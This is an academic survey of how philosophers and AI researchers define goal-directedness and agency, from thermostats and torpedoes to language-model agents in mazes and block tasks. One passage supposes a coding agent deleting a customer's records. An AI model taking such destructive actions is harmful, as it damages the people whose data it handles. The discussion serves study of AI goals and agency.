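Designed objects raise another difficulty. A thermostat switches the heating on because a metal strip bends, and its designer chose the strip because its bending tends to keep the room at the right temperature. By the same reasoning, the marble counts as goal-directed once somebody uses it to check whether a table is level, and so does the clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded. Wright has a separate formula for functions, which applies when a thing is there because of what it does. He could say that the marble and the clock have functions rather than goals, but it is not obvious why the same would not be true of the thermostat.

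The standard counterexample to historical accounts is a system that comes about by accident. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the homing torpedo, the duplicate would follow ships just as the original does. But nobody designed it, it has learned nothing, and it has no ancestors for selection to have worked on, so Wright's second clause is false of it. A defender can insist that the duplicate only moves as if it were pursuing ships. Then two physically identical torpedoes differ in whether they have a goal, and examining them could not reveal which one has it. This seems a serious drawback, at least for anyone interested in what the torpedo will do next.

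*Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) objects that, because of its first clause, the analysis cannot account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. An inventor may spend years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine, though nothing anyone does tends to produce one.

### Which cases each account admits

Whether some of the eight cases count as goal-directed depends on how long one watches them. A chess engine returns a single move and stops, but over a whole game it responds to each of its opponent's moves in a way that still tends towards winning. A chatbot's earlier words become input for its later ones, but this is feedback only in the broad sense unless the chatbot also detects and corrects its mistakes. The refund workflow can handle requests worded in many ways, but it has no alternative if the payment fails.

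| Case | Negative feedback | Plasticity and persistence | Wright's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, through design |
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, unless Nagel's extra condition excludes it | No, unless someone uses it as an instrument |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes, through design |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, through selection |
| Chess engine | Over a whole game | Over a whole game | Yes, through design |
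| Chatbot answering one question | Only if it corrects its own draft | Slightly | Yes, through design and training |
| Fixed workflow | No | Slightly | Yes, through design |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, through design and training |

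## Goals ascribed because they predict behaviour

If lightning assembled an exact copy of a homing torpedo, only the original would have a goal on Wright's account. A captain who saw the copy coming would still find it useful to treat it as trying to hit the ship. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks this kind of usefulness justifies ascribing a goal. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that supposing it has them helps to predict its behaviour, so its history and inner workings matter only indirectly.

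Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system wants and what it ought to believe given what it has perceived, then expects it to do whatever is rational in light of both. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, and the design stance, which bases them on what the thing is built to do. For example, someone taking the design stance expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for.

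In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the physical and intentional stances on three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws give the exact path of a falling stone, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola rather than another curve. A thermostat is borderline because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a program that plays Go well would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and very informative to an opponent.

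The intentional stance also works for some cases where the definitions based on pattern or history failed. It describes the cat at the empty mousehole as believing that there may be a mouse inside, and the inventor of the perpetual-motion machine as believing that such a machine is possible. Neither description requires the goal to be achieved. However, an observer who can choose both the beliefs and the desires can fit them to almost any behaviour.

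### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

This problem became prominent in a debate about whether advanced AI systems would pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time they swap a fruit for one they prefer. A trader can lead them from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to an apple, leaving them three pence poorer. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that a system which avoids losses of this kind must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

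The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this does not show the system to be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Therefore, the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

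Premise 1 is easy to prove. We can list what the system would do in every situation it could meet, then assign a utility of 1 to every possible history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history. The system then maximises utility by behaving as it already would. This works even for a creature that just twitches, the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

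Both of these replies to Shah accept that any behaviour maximises something. The first calls his argument "technically sound" but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The second holds that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Other critics add that developers train AI systems on outcomes, which would weed out a system that ran round in circles. These are reasons to expect that future AI systems will have goals, but they don't explain what it is to have one. If everything behaves as though it were maximising something, as premise 1 implies, then behaving that way can't distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't.

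McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result that also covers beliefs. In their framework, an observer interprets a system by describing an imaginary world, which stands for what the system believes, and an event in that world that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would make success more likely in that world. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For instance, an observer could suppose that the twitching creature believes success is impossible, in which case no other policy would do better than twitching.

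McGregor and colleagues think it is worth explaining how even a thermostat can resemble an agent, whether or not it lacks something that a true agent needs. They consider it a strength that the same system allows several interpretations. But this means an interpretation can fit a system perfectly without being evidence that the system has a goal.

Dennett's view suggests a partial answer. A utility function constructed to fit the twitching creature does not help predict its behaviour, because writing the function requires already knowing what the creature will do. By contrast, "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that helps predict moves nobody has yet seen. Turning this into a test requires a way to measure how much ascribing a goal improves prediction, and a baseline for comparison.

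### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with mechanisms. They call a system a "device" if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it better, and an "agent" if a goal does, so "agent" here does not imply that the thing acts in any stronger sense. An observer decides between them in four steps:

1. List the possible rules and give each a weight.
2. List the possible goals, give each a weight, and work out what a system with that goal would do if it usually chose the best action but sometimes made mistakes.
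3. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each list, averaging over the list's members by weight.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, starting from even odds.

If *A* is the average probability under the goals and *D* the average under the rules, the result is:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The weights address the case of the twitching creature. Because they must add up to one, a list that contains a special utility function for every possible behaviour has to give nearly all of those functions a tiny weight. Tailoring a goal to the behaviour afterwards therefore gains very little.

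Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The list of goals had four entries, one for reaching each balloon. The rules depended only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, but there were still more than 100 trillion possible rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path under each list, so a lower number means a better prediction.

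| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

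For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that the method does not require a system to pursue its goal well.

The verdicts depend heavily on which goals are listed. One might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues reply that a simple reactive rule makes this description unnecessary. That may be right, but the calculation didn't test it, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. In another trial, the triangle appeared to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the list included goals that allowed switching, the path scored 30.30 as an agent and 64.49 as a device, and the lower score made it an agent. Without switching, the agent score was 92.14, which made it a device.

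A longer list of mechanisms causes a different problem. Anything that pursues a goal does so by some mechanism, so a complete list would include a program that plans a route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues point out that if computing time is ignored, describing a goal-seeker as a device adds only the fixed length of such a program, which limits how strongly behaviour can favour a goal over a mechanism. An observer can penalise slow programs instead, but devices may then be penalised so heavily that everything looks like an agent, and goals need a penalty to compensate. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, and call their definition relative.

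### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two other objections to this approach in *Discovering Agents*. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that ascribing a goal cannot shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does, and a system can do something optimally by accident, as when a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe and stop the water.

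"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition. The twitching creature is not an agent either, assuming it would twitch in the same way whatever effect the twitching had.

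They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, left becomes the better choice. If the mouse still goes right after enough trials to discover the change, it was not going right for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those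 decisions serve.

The thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment. Once training stops, the policy is fixed and in general is not an agent.

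Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple systems get their goals. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the thermostat or the trained system is doing now, because the adapting happened elsewhere. The torpedo alone would also fail the test, since it would keep steering the wrong way if someone reversed its rudder.

A coding agent is harder to classify. Suppose a command that used to copy files now deletes them. The agent may notice the missing files and stop using the command, although nothing in its language model has changed. Its policy has changed if "policy" means how it goes about the task from one step to the next, but not if it means a rule for what to write after every possible conversation, because the agent has applied the same rule to new text. Kenton and colleagues explain adaptation by imagining that the mouse repeats the task and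 learns between episodes, so how to classify the coding agent depends on whether an episode is one step or a whole session.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also defines goal-directedness in terms of prediction, but treats it as a matter of degree. Under its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function.

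A supposed goal does not by itself say how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a model policy for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect, so as not to assume anything more about the system. ("Entropy" is a measure of this randomness.) The score is then:

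MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*D* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

*π* is the system's actual policy, *U* the utility function, and *q* any of the model policies. *D* is the action the system takes, *s* the information it has at the time, and *n* the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows *π*. The formula takes how well the best model policy predicts the system and subtracts how well random guessing would.

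When there is only one decision to make, the model policies all have the same form:

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* *u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* *u*(*d*′, *s*))

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *d* in situation *s*, and the sum covers every available action *d*′. The number *β* stands for competence. At zero the policy is random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

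Suppose a mouse can go left or right, can tell which side the cheese is on, and heads for it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

1. The best model policy also heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires *β* = ln 2.
2. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 = −0.69.
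4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, the best model policy gives each choice the mouse makes a probability of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options.

A thermostat can score just as high. Suppose the room is either too cold or warm enough, the thermostat can switch the heating on or off, and the right setting is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. If the thermostat always switches correctly, the best model policy again gives each of its choices a probability of 1, and the score is 0.69. Scores also add up over decisions, so a thermostat that makes 100 such choices correctly, each with only one right answer, scores about 69, far more than a mouse that makes one correct choice.

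The formula does not require *D* to be a decision in the ordinary sense, so the marble can be given a score too. If it starts on the left or right side of the bowl, *D* is the direction in which it rolls, and reaching the bottom is worth +1, then the marble always rolls toward the bottom and scores 0.69. It gets this score because MEG compares the supposed goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues would also compare it with a mechanical explanation, and gravity predicts both the marble's direction and its speed. MEG correctly shows that the marble's arrival at the bottom is no accident, but most people mean more than that by having a goal.

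A policy that achieves the worst possible outcome also scores as high as the best. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, because *β* can be negative, and the model then correctly predicts that the mouse will choose wrongly every time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could instead give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. That would be sensible for a thermostat wired in reverse, since it seems odd to call it highly directed towards keeping a room comfortable.

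An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can test a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score, but this brings back the triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, if the class is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by defining utility over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. But someone still has to choose the variables, and they may leave out what the system is pursuing.

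They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes pushes the system towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to four. The score for that goal fell, although each policy was still optimal, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of aiming for the target. When the observer could choose the utility function, the score stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the real one.

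### The eight cases

The table applies the three proposals informally, using the most obvious goal for each system.

| Case | Does a goal or a mechanism predict it better? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About equal | No, but its designers would | 0.69 for each correct choice |
| Marble in a bowl | Mechanism | No | 0.69 if it always rolls to the bottom |
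| Homing torpedo | About equal | No, but its designers would | High |
| Bacterium | About equal | No, but selection might change its descendants | Above zero, but well below the maximum |
| Chess engine | Goal | Only if someone gives it the new rules | High, since it picks one good move from many |
| Chatbot answering one question | Depends on the goals considered | Only if its text mentions the change, or after retraining | Depends on the variables chosen |
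| Fixed workflow | Mechanism | No, but its programmers would | Above zero if mostly the right customers get refunds |
| Coding agent | Goal | Yes within a session, on one reading of "policy" | High if it usually gets the tests to pass |

The three proposals differ most on simple cases. A thermostat can get a perfect score on MEG, be a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, and fail Kenton and colleagues' test, even though nobody disputes how it works.

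### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measurement of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections concern details of MEG. For example, if the mouse's grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MEG gives both a score of zero, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so strictly speaking all behaviour there is equally directed towards cheese.

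This seems to be an objection to reading the score as a full description of the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. A grid without cheese is a poor place to test whether a mouse wants cheese. The cat at the empty mousehole should likewise be tested somewhere that mice do appear.

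Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suggest that whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one models the situation, particularly on what it means to affect the outcome. If utility depends only on being swallowed, both moves have the same utility, every model policy chooses between them at random, and the formula gives a score of zero. If utility also depends on the route, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for preferring the left. The two scores measure different things, so they don't conflict, but the observer does have to choose which to measure.

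Their objection about how specifically to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or something to eat now. Adding another condition makes any of these descriptions more specific, and the behaviour observed so far may fit them all. MacDermott and colleagues' own proof illustrates the difficulty. It shows that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square is therefore at least as goal-directed towards the square as towards the cheese.

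Experiments can distinguish between any two of these descriptions, for example by moving the cheese to another square or replacing it with bread. A faulty test can similarly help to reveal what a coding agent is aiming at. But no finite series of experiments can distinguish between all the descriptions. A follower of Dennett can reply that this matters less than it seems to, since two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation likely to arise are equally good for prediction. This reply is weaker where safety is concerned, because the unlikely situation in which two descriptions predict different behaviour may be the one that causes harm.

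Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. If the mice are competing, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical limit on measuring teams of coding agents. It doesn't imply that the mice lack goals, since, as Rajcic and Søgaard observe, being unable to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

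In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for signs of goal-directedness inside language models. They trained versions of Llama 2 on mathematics problems, giving feedback either on every token (a word or part of one) or on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even after training on a second set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, by analogy with systems that must plan many steps ahead for a rare reward. The classifier detected how the models had been trained, so its relevance to goals depends on that analogy.

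Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system. Different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, and a mouse may be searching for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then used further classifiers to predict from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This does not refute Xu and Rivera's experiment, because they used the activity of a running model, and goals are hard to detect in raw weights.

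Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not any underlying property of the system. (Whether agency as a whole depends on the observer's frame of reference is a separate dispute.) They would still accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. This leaves less disagreement than their title suggests. Orseau and colleagues already call their definition relative, and although observers are free to choose the variables and utility function, any two who make the same choices will both give the first mouse a score of 0.19.

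### Do language models use the abilities they have?

MEG tends to be low for a system that is trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with the best it could have done given its measured abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

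Each term is an average result on the task. If random choices produced towers averaging 15 cm, a model's abilities allowed an average of 18 cm, and its towers averaged 17 cm, its score would be 2/3. A model with poor abilities would still score 1 if its results were as good as those abilities allowed.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all since superseded, on tasks involving three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs of each. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers estimated the best possible result in three steps:

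1. They gave the model the separate task of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that then seemed tallest.
3. They averaged the heights of the resulting towers.

Most models performed below what their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and it was uncertain whether they fell short at all on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them.

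Everitt and colleagues tested whether the longer conversation explained the Gemini models' worse performance on the whole task by leading them through its parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better with this guidance, so length was not the main cause. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable feature of each model. But all four tasks involved blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings.

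The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may also be pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be doing that quite effectively. A very simple system can also get a high score. A thermostat that always switches as well as its parts allow would score 1, higher than most of these language models.

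### Looking for the beliefs behind the behaviour

A system may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. An observer taking the intentional stance can explain this by ascribing a false belief to the system, but an observer who can invent beliefs freely can excuse any failure. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the beliefs independently in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

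In one study, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigated mazes presented as text showing the whole grid. It attempted each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to an incidental feature of the layout.

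Keys affected the model's behaviour even when they were useless. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a key that lay on one of them 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. An observer who assumes that the model is trying to reach the goal square can therefore predict most of what it does, but one who also knows that it tends to pick up keys will predict its behaviour better.

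They next trained a classifier to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The classifier was right about 70% of the time, and usually placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of the truth. The researchers used its output to draw a map of the maze as the model supposedly represented it, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map.

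Arghal and colleagues infer that the model often failed because its picture of the maze was blurred, not because it lacked goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A maze offers only four moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Errors in the decoded map may also come from the classifier rather than the model. Averaged across maze sizes, the real maze accounted for about 87% of the model's moves and the decoded map for about 82.5%. The researchers think the decoded map did worse because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

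The model's activity also contained some information about its plans. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, a second classifier predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activity from before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. The best classifier for the first five moves in a row used activity from before reasoning and got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

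If the model uses an internal map to choose its moves, changing the map should change the moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze with a different goal or starting square. The model's choices changed only when they altered all its layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Altering a single layer at the points where the classifier had read the map had no effect. The classifier had found information about the maze at those points, but the experiment did not show that the model uses it to choose its moves.

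## Whether pursuing a goal is enough to make something an agent

People who agree that GPT-OSS-20B was trying to reach the goal square of its maze could still disagree about whether the model acted. A homing torpedo also tries, in some sense, to reach a ship, but most people would say that the crew attacked the ship and the torpedo was only their weapon.

Much academic work on AI treats anything that behaves as if it pursued a goal as an agent. The obvious argument against this is:

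1. If goal-directed behaviour is enough to make something an agent, then everything that shows goal-directed behaviour is an agent.
2. Thermostats and homing torpedoes show goal-directed behaviour.
3. Thermostats and homing torpedoes are not agents.
4. Therefore, goal-directed behaviour is not enough to make something an agent.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to deny a premise.

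### How much goal-directedness?

Premise 1 only spells out what "enough" means, but a defender of the view can say that the premise misstates it. A lot of goal-directedness might be enough to make something an agent, and a thermostat might have too little, just as three grains of sand are too few to make a heap.

It is hard to find a measure of goal-directedness that ranks simple devices below animals. On maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a thermostat that always switches correctly scores as high as a mouse that always heads for the cheese. Counting the kinds of disturbance a system can overcome would rank the thermostat lower, but it would also rank a torpedo, which copes with currents and evasive turns, above a sphex wasp, which restarts its routine whenever someone moves its prey. We could keep adjusting the measure until it ranked every case correctly, but we would need to know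 beforehand which cases were agents.

### Do thermostats have goals?

Premise 2 is false if Kenton and colleagues' test is the right one, because neither the thermostat nor the torpedo would adapt if its actions began to have different effects. But a thermostat with one extra part would pass the test. After each switch, the part checks whether the room's temperature has moved towards the set temperature. If it has moved away several times running, the part reverses the rule for when to switch the heater on. This thermostat would adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The change takes only a few more lines of code, though, and someone who denied that the ordinary thermostat was an agent is unlikely to change their mind because of them.

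Others deny premise 2 because the temperature on the dial is the owner's goal, not the thermostat's. But anyone who requires the goal to be the system's own accepts that goal-directed behaviour alone is not enough for agency.

### Minimal agents

The remaining option is to accept that thermostats and torpedoes are minimal agents. The history of the subject gives this view some support. According to *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025), philosophers used to hold that action requires reason and that reason requires language. This view excluded infants and all other animals, and it has recently been heavily criticised. Someone who now counts apes, bees and perhaps bacteria as agents can fairly ask why thermostats should be excluded. Being only a bending strip of metal is not enough to rule a thermostat out, since a bacterium is only chemistry, and perhaps anything looks less like an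 agent once we know how it works.

However, people who count a simple organism as an agent usually have reasons beyond its pursuit of a goal. Wong reports that physiologists think of action as flexible, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism, as opposed to a reflex. The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a notion of primitive agency that does not require reasons or a mind, and Wong thinks this notion might leave room for artificial agents. But Burge does require the whole organism to coordinate its behaviour. A bacterium arguably does this, while a thermostat seems to have nothing to coordinate. So someone can count bacteria as agents without having to count thermostats too.

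Calling the thermostat a minimal agent is not absurd, but it does not clarify the idea of an AI actor. If the coding agent and the thermostat are both agents, being an agent does not make the deletion of a customer's records the coding agent's own doing. That would require something other than goal-directed behaviour, which the thermostat also has.

### The person and the pupils

Wong separates two easily confused questions: whether a system is an agent, and whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. The thermostat argument is about the first question. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt began with the second, and with people, who are undisputedly agents. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, he asks how what a person does differs from what merely happens to them.

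A person's pupils dilate when the light fades. Frankfurt counts this as purposive movement because a mechanism controls how wide the pupils open, but the person does not dilate them. A movement in someone's body can therefore be directed at an outcome without being something they do.

Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour, quoted in full in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), has two conditions. The behaviour must be open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. The second condition is presumably meant to exclude things like a marble in a bowl. If the marble is flicked, gravity and the shape of the bowl help explain both how far it travels and why it rolls back.

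Frankfurt adds that purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. An agent can guide behaviour without constantly correcting it. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may never touch the controls, but is still guiding the car because they are ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci points out that this account avoids circularity, because if guiding required the agent to act, the definition of action would presuppose action.

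Breathing causes trouble for this account. *Agentially Controlled Action* describes how ordinary, unnoticed breathing works:

1. Receptors in the brainstem and near the large arteries monitor the blood, mainly for carbon dioxide.
2. If the level departs too far from normal, they signal the respiratory centres in the brainstem.
3. Those centres change the depth and rhythm of the breath through the diaphragm and other muscles.

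Automatic breathing is goal-directed and controlled, but intuitively the person is not doing it. Yet the person could take over at any moment, just as Frankfurt's coasting driver could take the wheel. If readiness to intervene were enough for guidance, all breathing by a waking adult would be action. The paper concludes that people control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, and that in real actions they do so constantly, in small ways. Deliberate breathing also involves the motor cortex and cerebellum, so it differs physically from automatic breathing. The coasting driver is harder to explain on this account. Keeping a steady hand on the wheel could count as a small intervention, but the driver might not even do that.

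A defender of goal-directedness can accept everything Frankfurt says about pupils but attribute the dilation to the mechanism in the iris instead of the person. The mechanism is then a minimal agent inside a larger one. I think this reply is consistent, but it implies that every person contains many agents, and that goal-directed behaviour by a part does not show that the whole has acted. Likewise, if a software harness automatically resends a request after a network failure, that is no evidence that the language model is persistent.

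### Which guidance belongs to the spider?

Frankfurt argues that guidance does not require distinctively human abilities, such as reflection. His example is a spider, which is active when it walks across its web but not when a boy moves its legs with strings. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, from a philosophy course, reconstructs his argument as follows. The contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders do not have intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people.

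Both main assumptions are open to doubt. The lecturer first thought it hopeless to argue that spiders have intentions but later marked that remark with an "oops", and *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* returns to the question using research on spider cognition. The lecturer also suspects that the two contrasts may not be the same. Perhaps a person and a spider both produce their own walking, but only the person's walking depends on a plan.

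Another problem is that many things guide a spider, including the shape of its web, so Frankfurt has to distinguish the spider's own guidance from the rest. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* gives the example of a jumping spider that walks towards its prey and then touches something toxic, which makes its legs contract. The spider guides the walk but not the contraction, though both come from inside it and are useful to it. Looking for a representation of a goal doesn't solve the problem, because when a person picks up an apple, their motor system represents how far each finger should bend, and these representations belong to the motor system rather than the person.

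Buehler proposes that guidance is the individual's own when it is controlled by a central structure that coordinates the individual's subsystems. In primates, he identifies this with executive control, which switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active and suppresses distractions. His evidence concerns how primates direct their visual attention, and he conjectures that the proposal extends to other animals. If the conjecture is right, it gives a principled reason for treating the thermostat and the spider differently. The coding agent may be more like the spider, because the results of all its tools go to one model, which selects the next action. But Buehler was not writing about software, and receiving all the results may fall far short of executive control.

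### A table of perfect moves

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet differ in whether their behaviour was intelligent, because of how they processed information. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The list would be far too long for anyone to build, but Block's argument required only that such a machine be possible. He thought all the intelligence in the conversation would belong to the programmers.

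Chess endings avoid the objection that conversation would expose the machine because a list written in advance could not include today's news. Nothing outside the board matters in a chess ending. Programmers have already compiled tables that record the result, with best play, of every position with seven pieces or fewer. Turning these into a list with one winning move for each winnable position would be routine. A machine that looked up its moves in this list would beat any opponent from any of those positions. It would be plastic and persistent, and it would get a perfect score on MEG. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably also favour a goal over a mechanism, because the list is enormous and "it wants to win" is short. But nothing in the machine compares moves or represents winning.

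The difference is easy to miss because we naturally say that the machine "chose" to give up its rook, which already suggests that it considered an alternative. Block makes a similar point about "throwing" in a later chapter. The same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

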